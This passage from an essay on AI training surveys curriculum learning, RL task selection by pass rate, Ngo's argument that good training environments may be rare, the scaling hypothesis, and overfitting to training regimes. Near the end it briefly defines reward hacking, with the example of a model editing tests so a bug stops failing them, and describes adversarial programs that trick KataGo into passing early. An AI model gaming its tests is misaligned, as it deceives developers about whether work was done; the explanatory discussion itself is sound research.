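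He also described a case in which starting small usually makes training fail. Suppose a network must output 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. If the trainer at first holds back the example in which both inputs are 1, the other three examples, though correct, also fit a simpler rule: output 1 if either input is 1. The network learns this rule and typically cannot unlearn it when the missing example arrives.

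Elman's main result did not hold up well. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained similar networks on six versions of a similar language, most of them with English-like restrictions on meaning, such as allowing only dogs to bark. In 240 runs, starting with simple sentences never did better on average than starting with the full language, and it usually did worse. It hurt particularly on the version most like Elman's. Rohde and Plaut used different training settings, including much larger initial weights, so Elman's network may have failed at first because of his settings, although he had tried several. Their explanation is that such networks learn simple regularities before complex ones anyway, so nobody needs to sort the sentences.

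The term "curriculum learning" got a formal definition from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*:

Q_λ(z) ∝ W_λ(z) P(z)

P(z) is how often an example z occurs in the material the learner must eventually master, and Q_λ(z) is how often it occurs in training at stage λ, which runs from 0 to 1. W_λ(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. In a curriculum, no example's weight may fall, the variety of the examples (their entropy) must keep rising, and every weight must end at 1. A curriculum in this sense starts with a narrow set of examples and only adds to it. Elman's five phases would not qualify, because he discarded the simple sentences.

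In one of their experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of its training time on squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It also beat a network that trained on both sets together from the start, so the extra examples alone did not explain the gain. In another experiment, a language model read Wikipedia with a vocabulary that grew from the 5,000 most common words to 20,000. This curriculum produced a statistically significant but very small gain. The logarithm of the right word's rank among the model's guesses averaged 2.78, against 2.83 without the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, that is roughly the difference between 16th and 17th place out of 20,000.

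Bengio and colleagues also suggested that a learner should concentrate on examples at the edge of its ability, "neither too easy nor too hard". This idea has been more useful in RL than their definition of a curriculum.

### Ordering images and text

In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to test whether the order of examples matters. They compared shuffled examples with easy-first order, hard-first order, and a control that added examples to the training set over time in random order. With ordinary amounts of training, no order was significantly better than shuffling. Easy-first order helped when many labels were wrong, and when they cut training from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352.

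They also found that networks of similar design learn the same images in much the same order, even from shuffled data. This supports Rohde and Plaut's explanation in a different domain. A shuffled set contains easy examples throughout, and a network trained by gradient descent learns those first, so sorting the examples beforehand is mostly redundant.

Pretraining is more like the case with little training time, since a language model usually sees each text only once. Easy-first order might therefore help, and it does somewhat. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained over 200 models and sorted their text by measures such as the variety of its vocabulary. With good combinations of measure and schedule, models matched the shuffled baseline's best score in 18% to 45% fewer steps, though the lead usually narrowed by the end. Using sorted text only as a warm-up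 before shuffled text produced more lasting gains, of up to 3.5%.

The benefit also seems to shrink as models grow. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Sorting the text made training more stable for the smallest models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters, so sorting may help less in models hundreds or thousands of times larger. The study also shows how hard it is to change only the order. Sorting by word frequency put more code early and more general web pages late, so the topics changed along with the difficulty.

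*What Should Data Teach?* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison, in which models trained on the same warm-up text in three different orders. They ended with perplexities of 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70, a spread of less than half a percent. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better.) When Nvidia changed which web text its models trained on, their test average moved by seven points. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly because the measures differ, but the contrast between changing the order and changing the text fits the rest of the evidence.

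Order can matter much more in some cases. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), models trained on textbook proofs in chapter order scored 5.65 to 8.50 points higher than models trained on them in reverse. Reverse order is a weak baseline, however, because nobody would teach mathematics that way. *Curriculum Learning as Transport* (2026) tested a gradual shift from easy to hard on artificial tasks. This schedule beat its reverse by 13.5 points after a little pretraining, but by only 2.3 after full pretraining. Its lead over a fixed mixture with the same total exposure to each task fell from 3.9 points to 0.2.

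Curricula help most when a small model is trained on little text. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) orders examples by an estimate of how much each one influences the model, with no human judgment of what is simple. In the best case, this beat random order by 12.42 points. A curriculum may be worth using when training on a child's hundred million words, but a large model trained on trillions of tokens has much less to gain.

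Developers still care about order, often because they want the best text near the end. But the step size, η, usually shrinks as training finishes, so the best text arrives when the model is hardly changing. *Puro-2B* (2026) deals with this by continuing at a constant step size and averaging six late versions of the model. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) places the best text where the finished model will retain it most strongly, which need not be the end of training. In a first stage of nearly a trillion tokens, *ZGCM-1* (2026) sorted the general text from simple to complex vocabulary. The model got better at code and mathematics and slightly worse at general text. These improvements are worthwhile, but nothing in them suggests that a better order would turn a language model into a more human-like mind.

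### Why order matters more in reinforcement learning

In pretraining, a model still learns something from a sentence far beyond its ability, because it gives the right token some probability and the update can raise that probability. But the model learns nothing from an RL task that is far too hard for it.

A common RL method, group relative policy optimization, compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, as in the bug-fixing example, but also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage:

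A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts pass, with a reward R of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no signal.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to rare successes. A single success in eight gets +2.65. Some developers leave out the division, in which case a single success gets +0.88, only slightly more than the +0.75 that each success gets when there are two.

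Practitioners therefore choose tasks by how often the current model passes them. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, and one said that a developer might drop a task once the rate reached about 70%. The lower limit depends on the number of rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight contains at least one success only about 15% of the time, while a group of 64 does about 73% of the time. The upper limit has more to do with efficiency. At 70%, about 94% of groups of eight still contain both successes and failures, but the model would probably learn more if the computation went to other tasks.

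This window moves as the model improves, which is why order matters. If the model gets each step of a three-step job right 10% of the time, it completes the whole job once in a thousand attempts, and a group of 64 rollouts will usually contain no success. If it first practices the steps separately until it gets each right 60% of the time, it will complete the job about 22% of the time, which makes a previously useless training task a good one. One of the interviewees suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the impossible ones may become learnable later.

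Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tried training on easy tasks before hard ones in five text environments: online shopping (WebShop), answering questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items as in *Minecraft* (TextCraft), household chores (AlfWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI). They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using eight rollouts per task, and tested each model in the environment it was trained in. The scores below are for all test tasks, easy and hard.

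| Environment | 3B, mixed | 3B, easy then hard | 3B, hard only | 7B, mixed | 7B, easy then hard | 7B, hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 87.9 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 83.0 | 84.2 |
| SearchQA | 41.8 | 38.5 | 35.3 | 46.1 | 44.8 | 46.9 |
| TextCraft | 73.9 | 76.3 | 72.3 | 80.9 | 83.8 | 81.3 |
| AlfWorld | 91.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.0 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
| BabyAI | 86.6 | 89.3 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 86.5 |

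Training on easy tasks first beat mixing them in seven of the ten cases. It lost on SearchQA with both models and on WebShop with the larger one. One of the seven wins is doubtful because the larger model's mixed run on AlfWorld scored over 97 on both the easy and the hard tasks, which does not fit its overall score of 92.0. The average advantage over mixing was only about 0.6 points, while RL of any kind often added tens of points. Easy-then-hard beat hard-then-easy more consistently, in nine of the ten cases.

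The easy tasks seem to have helped the larger model less. Training on hard tasks alone beat easy-then-hard in three of its five environments and in none of the smaller model's. This fits the idea of a window, because the larger model already scored between 10 and 48 on the hard tasks before RL, so most groups of eight probably contained some success. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about tasks the model almost never passes, where practicing easier ones first should matter most.

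Starting with easy problems also has a drawback. As RL proceeds, a model's attempts become less varied, so it is less likely to find a solution to a hard problem by chance. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* that easy-to-hard order made a coding model learn faster but left it weaker on harder problems. Starting with medium problems and then moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. Starting with the hardest made the outcome depend heavily on luck, because so few early attempts succeeded. Many of the differences between orders were marginal.

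They also built 1,012 chains of related problems. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings, the medium one is to find the smallest sector that covers a list of bearings, and the hard one is to find such a sector at every point of a network. Training on these chains helped the model solve their medium and hard problems more than training on unrelated problems of equal difficulty did, but the gains on outside tests were modest.

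Developers can automate much of this with a program that measures pass rates and chooses tasks within the window, which requires no theory of the right order. But the program can't choose an intermediate task that nobody has made. In the three-step job, someone needs to supply tasks and graders for the separate steps, so the problem becomes making the tasks rather than ordering them.

### What children get

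Elman pointed out that children hear examples of every part of the adult language from the beginning, rather than in a careful order. Adults adjust their speech to children to some extent, but it isn't clear that they simplify its grammar. The child's memory and attention span do grow, however, which is why Elman ran his experiment with a limited memory. A baby's body also imposes a rough order on experience, since a newborn sees poorly and cannot crawl.

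Nearly all children share this rough order, so it could be part of why they learn so well, but the evidence for that is thin. Rohde and Plaut's networks learned well with a full memory from the start. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* also questions whether children learn languages especially efficiently, since an adult who studied for hours every day would not need 18 years to reach native ability. If that is right, a small and growing memory may hinder learning more than it helps.

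Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, makes a much stronger claim about content. He agrees that the human brain is essentially an enlarged primate brain, and thinks that people surpass other animals because culture passes on what earlier generations learned. He thinks a human brain that grew up among animals would be only the brain of a clever animal.

Nobody can ethically test this, and children who suffer extreme neglect usually lack food, safety and affection as well as teaching. But the modest version of the claim is surely true, since no child would work out algebra or the germ theory of disease alone. It is less clear that education explains the whole difference between people and other animals. Elman (1999) notes in *Origins of language* that chimpanzees do not acquire human language however human-like their upbringing. A good education is therefore not enough by itself,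 because its results depend heavily on the brain being taught. Culture also had to begin with people nobody had taught.

Cannell's claim does not support the idea that training lacks a special order. It is about what people learn from one another, and language models already train on a large share of what human culture has written down, which may be a large part of why they are so capable.

Of the four things, then, content is the one missing according to premise 3. A better order brings modest gains, and developers can find much of that order by measuring pass rates. Models can already act in RL, but only inside environments that people or programs have made. Feedback is harder to separate from content, because a task without a grader is useless for RL. The premise is most plausible as a claim that we lack tasks and graders for the parts of human competence that people rarely write down,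 such as noticing that a plan has gone wrong.

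## Are good training environments common or rare?

If developers lack the right training content, how hard it is to find depends on how many kinds would work. Perhaps a large enough network would become generally intelligent in almost any rich environment, and developers need only pick one. Or perhaps hardly any environment would have this effect. Richard Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020) argued that people should take this second possibility seriously.

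Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, starts from premise 2. He assumes that future networks will be powerful but have few built-in assumptions, so what they learn will depend mainly on their environment. He uses "environment" broadly, for any training material, including a body of text. In the rest of his essay, he argues for premise 3.

### Two questions about a landscape

In a loss landscape, each location is one setting of a network's parameters, and the height of the ground is the loss. Gradient descent starts at a random location and moves downhill. Some locations, perhaps very few, are networks that would count as generally intelligent. Ngo asks how much lower these locations are than the others, and whether the downhill paths reach them or end in a hollow along the way.

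An environment may favor general intelligence without training being able to find it. In chess, general intelligence brings no advantage over a good specialist. In a realistic simulation of running a company, a generally intelligent network would surely do best, but training might never produce one. Early on, a few crude tricks, such as cutting every cost, might lower the loss faster than any step toward understanding the business, and training could get stuck there. Elman's network with two inputs got stuck in a similar way, as it typically could not unlearn the overly simple rule it had learned first.

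The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, generally intelligent networks do far better than others and training readily produces them. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made of many separate tasks, and that most training produces a collection of narrow skills. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, pointed out that the hard paths hypothesis could be true even if general intelligence were the best strategy in almost every environment, because gradient descent follows the steepest slope, which may lead toward narrow skills.

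### Chess, Go and StarCraft

Ngo's main evidence is the history of AI. Researchers expected chess to require general intelligence, and later had similar hopes for Go and the strategy game StarCraft. Programs eventually played all three about as well as the best people or better, but they were useless for anything else.

Some of these cases are better evidence than others. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on fast search and rules that people wrote, and it hardly learned. It shows that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but not that training on chess fails to produce it. AlphaZero is a better example because it learned from millions of games, though its network could output only board-game moves and so had little chance of developing broader abilities. The games show that a narrow environment produces narrow skill, but they are much weaker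 evidence about what a wide environment would produce.

Ngo also warns that anyone who thinks they have found tasks that lead to general intelligence should explain why they are in a better position than the earlier researchers who thought the same. The warning applies to mathematics too. If a model proves a famous conjecture, such proofs may need less general intelligence than mathematicians believed. Unlike Deep Blue, however, the same model can also write software and explain a tax form.

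Ngo thinks the pattern arises because the loss measures performance only on the tasks in training. Large networks can even memorize random answers, so a low loss doesn't prove that a network has understood anything. One remedy is to train on many tasks, but no developer could cover more than a small part of what people do. Another is regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental features of its examples, for instance by penalizing large weights. Ngo expects regularization to help, but he doubts that anyone knows how it relates to the broader generalization that lets people do mathematics, which they didn't evolve to do. Sutskever has since raised a similar worry about models trained with RL.

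This reasoning shows that nothing guarantees general ability, but it doesn't show that general ability is unlikely. A general method may sometimes be the easiest way to do well on the training tasks.

### What human evolution can show

People evolved general intelligence in an environment that nobody designed for the purpose. This is an obvious objection to the claim that suitable environments are rare.

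Ngo replies that people would observe this however rare such environments were. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analyze the problem in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. Whether human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it developed, so our own existence may not be evidence for either possibility.

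Whether good training environments are common or rare depends on a dispute in probability theory. Suppose a god tosses a fair coin. On heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing all this and find that you are in room 7.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of your kind who exist. Before seeing your room number, you think heads and tails are equally likely. A room number of 10 or less is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1 in 100 chance if it landed tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is evidence for whatever would create more people like you. You therefore start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, and seeing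 a room number of 10 or less makes the odds even.

The Self-Sampling Assumption supports Ngo's argument if the observers in question are evolved intelligent beings. All such beings come from planets where intelligence arose, so our existence is no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. The Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds in favor of easy evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from so little observation. The same assumption also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, provided you gave the idea any chance at all. It seems wiser to look for evidence that doesn't depend on this assumption.

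Other animals provide some evidence about how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. Observers must find that intelligence evolved at least once, but they need not find that parts of it evolved again in separate lineages. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved impressive abilities separately. Cuttlefish can remember where and in what circumstances they learned something, although they lack the hippocampus that mammals use for such memories, according to the 2026 review *Time in mind*. Evolution therefore probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a crow. It may have needed luck before that, since nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, or afterwards, since only humans, among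 living species, do science.

Timing provides another clue. Call a step in evolution hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence and evolution completes them within the habitable period T, the chance that it has finished by an earlier time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have about 1.1 billion habitable years left. If evolving intelligent life takes seven hard steps, about 21% of the planets that manage it would do so as early as ours did, compared with only about 1% if it takes twenty. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably few hard steps, and at most one since the human and chimpanzee lineages split six million years ago.

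Human intelligence may have evolved without any highly improbable "hard steps". *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life. The paper presents this as a testable alternative and doesn't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends that model, partly by arguing that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation for why we have seen no sign of aliens.

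Most of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, don't matter to someone who starts with a computer. But if any step in the development of minds was hard, even Cotra's evolution anchor would be too low, because it counts the computation on one planet and success might have required many planets. The observer-selection argument removes much of the support that human evolution seemed to give the easy paths hypothesis, but it provides no support for hard paths.

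Ngo lists features that may have helped our ancestors develop general intelligence, including large groups, cooked meat, hunting together, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and a good voice. If general intelligence required all of these together, a suitable environment would be very hard to design. But they may only have helped, and nobody knows which of them were necessary.

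### Other animals with human-sized brains

Ngo proposes a thought experiment to get around our ignorance of what mattered. In it, an animal species gets as many neurons as a person has, in a brain that magically weighs no more than the old one and needs no energy. Its body stays the same, but its brain can keep evolving for about a hundred million years without any contact with people. Ngo asks how many species would come to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

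Ngo expects that most species would not reach human-level intelligence, whereas many should if easy paths to it are common. Nearly all would evolve new skills useful in their own way of life, but many are too solitary for language to help them much, or lack limbs that can use complex tools. Others might quickly become so good at exploiting their neighbors that more intelligence would bring no further benefit.

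Some real animals come close to part of this experiment. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that one African elephant had three times as many neurons as a person, but only a small share were in the cerebral cortex. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in a whale.

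| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

Elephants are social and long-lived, and their trunks can handle tools. They have far more neurons than Ngo's experiment would give them, but they do no science. However, about 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons there may serve the trunk or communication by very low-pitched sounds. Ngo predicts this kind of specialized use for extra neurons, though one brain and a guess about its function are weak evidence.

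If the cortex is what matters, the pilot whale is the most interesting animal to compare with us. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that it has more neurons there than any other mammal studied, including people. That would be good support for Ngo, because pilot whales have no hands and no science. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that such estimates are far too high because they rest on too few samples of tissue. They instead break down the tissue into a uniform liquid and count the cell nuclei in it. The older method had given minke whales 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times their figure. If they are right, no living animal has as many cortical neurons as we do, so none can test Ngo's claim.

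In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that thinking is inseparable from controlling a particular body and can't be reduced to a number of neurons. On this view, an octopus with 86 billion neurons would become better at living as an octopus. That agrees with Ngo's guess about the result, but it makes the test less fair. Mathematics and science are human specialties, so a test of how many species would develop them partly measures how many would become like humans.

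The thought experiment shows why a large brain in a demanding world may not be enough, but it cannot show how many environments would be, since nobody can run it and our guesses about other animals rest on the one success we know. It also leaves out AI systems' biggest advantage over animals. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* points out that chimpanzees evolved without a culture that builds on itself, whereas AI systems learn from ours from the beginning. An animal with a human-sized brain but no such culture is therefore a poor model for an AI system. Ngo also told Daniel Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, that people underrate the importance of cultural evolution.

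### The first replies

OpenAI had announced GPT-3 two months before Ngo's essay, and much of the discussion that followed was about what it meant.

Gwern denied that a lack of training environments was holding anyone back. Nobody had struggled with Go for lack of a simulator. Agents that failed at *Montezuma's Revenge* did not need more Atari games, and OpenAI's Universe, a large collection of games and web tasks for training agents, had not failed because it had too few tasks. GPT-3's training ended before it had covered all of its text once. Gwern questioned whether researchers would ever have so much computing power that their main problem was thinking of hard enough tasks to use it on.

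Ngo answered that progress on existing environments was the wrong measure, because different environments might bring general intelligence much closer. He also said that his claim was mainly about the coming decades, and asked whether people would know what to do with algorithms from ten years in the future and 10,000 times as much computation.

Gwern seems to have been right about 2020, but what he found hard to imagine has since partly happened, although computation is also still scarce. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 3,000 times as much computation as GPT-3's, and researchers have had six years to improve algorithms. For a while people knew to train on more text. They then turned to mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. Now developers pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single RL task, and they discard tasks that their models pass too often.

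Byrnes blamed the architecture, because he thought GPT-3 had already learned many human-like concepts from text and a better design would learn to reason from the same text. He also pointed out that language posed a chicken-and-egg problem for evolution, since speaking is useless without listeners who understand. AI systems avoid this problem because the language already exists. Ngo changed his essay to include this point.

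Ngo and Shah both thought that if a network learns to predict text without learning to reason, this suggests that predicting text doesn't require much reasoning. They thought a different architecture would then also fail to learn to reason, unless people built a great deal of knowledge into it. Byrnes believed that reasoning requires a system to construct and test explanations while it is running, and that no transformer of any size would do this.

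Later events support Ngo and Shah on this point. Leading language models still use transformers, but they can now reason well enough to do research in mathematics, in large part because they were trained with RL on problems with checkable answers. Byrnes could still be right that a different design would learn the same things with much less training.

A good learner may need very little. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from created one together. They lived among people who communicated and used tools, so they had something to build on, but nobody gave them a curriculum for grammar.

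Shah and Ngo also agreed that GPT-3 made the training environment look less important than they had thought. Shah had expected general AI to take longer than many of his colleagues did, partly because he believed in hard paths, and he now expected it sooner. In a discussion with Ngo in late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called GPT-3 some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, a leading believer in scale.

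### A curriculum nobody designed

The strongest reply to the hard paths hypothesis is that a suitable training environment already existed. People had filled the internet with text for their own reasons, and models trained on it learned an enormous range of skills.

Gwern explains how in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, his 2020 essay on GPT-3. He measures a model's error in bits per character, where the error is one bit if the model gave the correct character a probability of one half. A model that knows nothing has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common the letters and spaces are brings this down to about 5. Learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People guessing the next character have an error of about 0.7 bits.

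As the easy gains run out, a model can lower its error only by learning harder things. In a 73-character sentence about a woman named Janelle eating ice cream, a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on the only pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character. To avoid the loss, it must connect the pronoun with the name. Other predictions require it to know that ice cream left in a freezer stays frozen, or that a character who died ten sentences ago is unlikely to answer the door. A perfect predictor would have to follow arguments and guess what people are thinking, because the next word often depends on these things.

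This answers Ngo's question about the depth of the landscape. In text, unlike in chess, general ability lowers the loss, but only very slightly. Gwern estimates that mistakes like writing a dead person back to life add less than a few ten-thousandths of a bit per character to the loss. A model might therefore spend its whole training memorizing more facts and turns of phrase. Gwern admits that, for this reason, the argument had never quite convinced him. Learning general ability from text might have needed more text than exists, or impossibly large networks.

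Whether training leads to general ability depends on how varied the text is. In addition, for example, there are 10,000 pairs of whole numbers below 100, and Gwern thinks a network could memorize a table of that size in the space it would need for a general method of adding. For numbers below a million there are 10¹² pairs, so memorizing a table is impractical and the general method takes far less space. With enough varied examples, the general method becomes easier to learn. Something similar happened in CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to succeed on new ones.

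Text also contains many small tasks, such as lists to continue and questions to answer in a given style. A model predicts such text better if it can work out the task from a few examples. GPT-3 could do this for tasks as different as translation and unscrambling words, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

Gwern infers the strong scaling hypothesis from such results. According to this hypothesis, once developers have an architecture that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks on more data, and more sophisticated behavior will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. He contrasts this with a weaker version, which he attributes to DeepMind, in which scale is necessary but researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

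The models of 2025 and 2026 are impressive evidence for much of the strong hypothesis. In 2020 Gwern described a successor to GPT-3 that he expected people to find absurd. It would be 100 times larger and train on 100 times as much material, including video, with RL on thousands of tasks such as programming. An editor's note from October 2025 says that this is roughly what happened. Transformers trained on text became so general that a single model can now solve research-level mathematics, write software and discuss poetry. Someone who believed in hard paths in 2020 would not have expected one environment to lead to so much.

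However, as well as increasing scale, developers selected and rewrote the training text and added RL, so nobody knows how far next-word prediction alone would have gone. GPT-5 took less training computation than GPT-4.5, which suggests that by 2025 the kind of training mattered as well as the amount. Gwern's own prediction included RL on thousands of tasks, which someone has to make.

Good training environments could be extremely rare, even though developers had one, human writing, available from the start. Billions of people produced that writing over several thousand years, and there is only one body of it, so the success of training on it does not show that good environments are common.

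### What text leaves out

A defender of the hard paths hypothesis can therefore accept everything that text has achieved and ask what comes next.

The supply of training text is finite. In Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Hoffmann formula, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited data takes about 6.6 times as much text, so a developer who already uses 20 trillion tokens would need more than 130 trillion. Repeating and rewriting text helps, but only to a limited extent.

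A more important problem is that most text records people's conclusions but little of how they reached them. A published proof leaves out the three weeks its author spent on an approach that failed. A surgeon's notes record which vessel she tied off but not what made her hesitate. A perfect predictor would in principle infer the missing steps, since they affect the words that follow, but the effect is so slight that a model may learn little from trying.

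As a remedy, Ngo suggested in 2020 going through GPT-3's training text and marking what counts as good reasoning. RL does something similar without human annotators, by reinforcing whatever reasoning led to a correct answer. This supplies some of the reasoning process that the text omits, but only for tasks where someone has a way to grade the answers.

Results in mathematics show how much difference a grader makes. Ngo worried that an AI would need thousands or millions of example theories before it could produce new scientific theories. In mathematics this hasn't been a serious obstacle, because a computer can check a new proof and a model can learn from its own attempts. Ngo's worry still applies to work like developing a theory of depression or planning a new company, because no program can quickly check whether the result is any good.

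With RL, developers thus again face the choice that pretraining let them avoid, and each grader rewards success at its own task, as the score did in chess. The models now start with what they learned from text, so they have a much better chance than AlphaZero had of learning something general. Even so, better environments may not bring a sudden leap. Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* mostly dismisses the argument that they will push progress above its existing trend. The post calculated that, on that trend, AI systems would within three years complete half of the tasks that take a professional a month. The calculation covers only self-contained, easily checked tasks, for which suitable graders are easiest to make.

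## Overfitting to the training regime

A model overfits to its training regime when it does well on new tasks under the training conditions but badly under other conditions that call for similar abilities. Besides the tasks, the training conditions include how the environment words its observations, which commands the model can use, what kind of opponent it faces and what the grader happens to check. The model can come to depend on any of these, because the grader rewards whatever scores well under them. According to premise 4, this happens when developers train on the wrong things.

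### Related kinds of failure

In ordinary overfitting, a network memorizes its examples and fails on new ones from the same source, as the CoinRun agents did when they trained on only a few hundred levels. Developers catch this by testing on examples they held back from training, but that test misses overfitting to the training regime because the held-back examples come from the same regime.

Distribution shift is a change in the situations a model faces, regardless of how the model responds. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the images change, and a model trained on the old ones may or may not work on the new ones.

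*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails in more demanding conditions. One network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training set. It had learned to recognize each hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to guess from how common pneumonia was there. Animals take shortcuts too. Rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colors apart, despite their poor color vision, were actually smelling the paint.

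A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out examples but behave differently elsewhere. For example, two image classifiers might differ only in their random starting weights, yet only one works well on blurred photographs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from cases in which the training data favor the wrong rule. In one such case, doctors had drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they thought were cancerous, so a network trained on those pictures needed to use the ink to get the best possible score.

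Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by editing the tests so that a bug no longer makes them fail. It can happen without any change of conditions, because the grader measures the wrong thing even in training.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that underspecification could unify several of these ideas, including shortcut learning and distribution shift. Underspecification also describes overfitting to the training regime quite well, if we treat the environments, graders and interface as data that do not fully determine what the model learns.

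### What equal scores leave open

Write R_e(f) for the expected error of a model f in environment e, which is its average loss ℓ over tasks x drawn from that environment:

R_e(f) = E_{x∼e}[ℓ(f, x)]

In training, each environment supplies some share w_e of the tasks. In use, the model meets other environments with frequencies v_e. Its expected errors are then

R_train(f) = Σ w_e R_e(f), summed over the training environments

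R_new(f) = Σ v_e R_e(f), summed over the unseen environments

Gradient descent lowers an estimate of R_train. The calculation does not include R_new, so if two models have the same R_train, the loss gives no reason to prefer the one with the lower R_new.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so the network could classify every picture correctly by either shape or location. Testing on new pictures from the same source wouldn't reveal which rule it had learned. When the shapes appear in random places, the shape rule is still always right, but the location rule, which the network had learned, is right only half the time.

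The score alone can't determine which rule a network learns. In this example, the network's design made the difference. A convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have taken the shortcut. Much smaller differences can also matter. D'Amour and colleagues trained models for applications ranging from image recognition to predictions from medical records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In every application, they found that models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests could behave differently when conditions changed.

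Even so, R_new need not be high. A network's design may happen to favor the rule that people want, as the convolutional network's would have. More varied training also helps, because each new environment adds a term to R_train and can rule out some unwanted solutions. A few pictures with stars in the other corners would raise the location rule's error, but any number of extra pictures from the original source would not. This may be why Geirhos and colleagues saw no sign in 2020 that larger datasets were getting rid of shortcuts.

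### Superhuman Go programs that lose to odd play

Go is the best historical case, because the programs that failed were far better than any person at the game they had trained on. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check what KataGo's network would do in any position, but it could not read the weights and could make only legal moves.

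Training the first adversary took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo chose moves without looking ahead. The researchers then blocked such passes by hand and trained another adversary, which exploited a deeper weakness.

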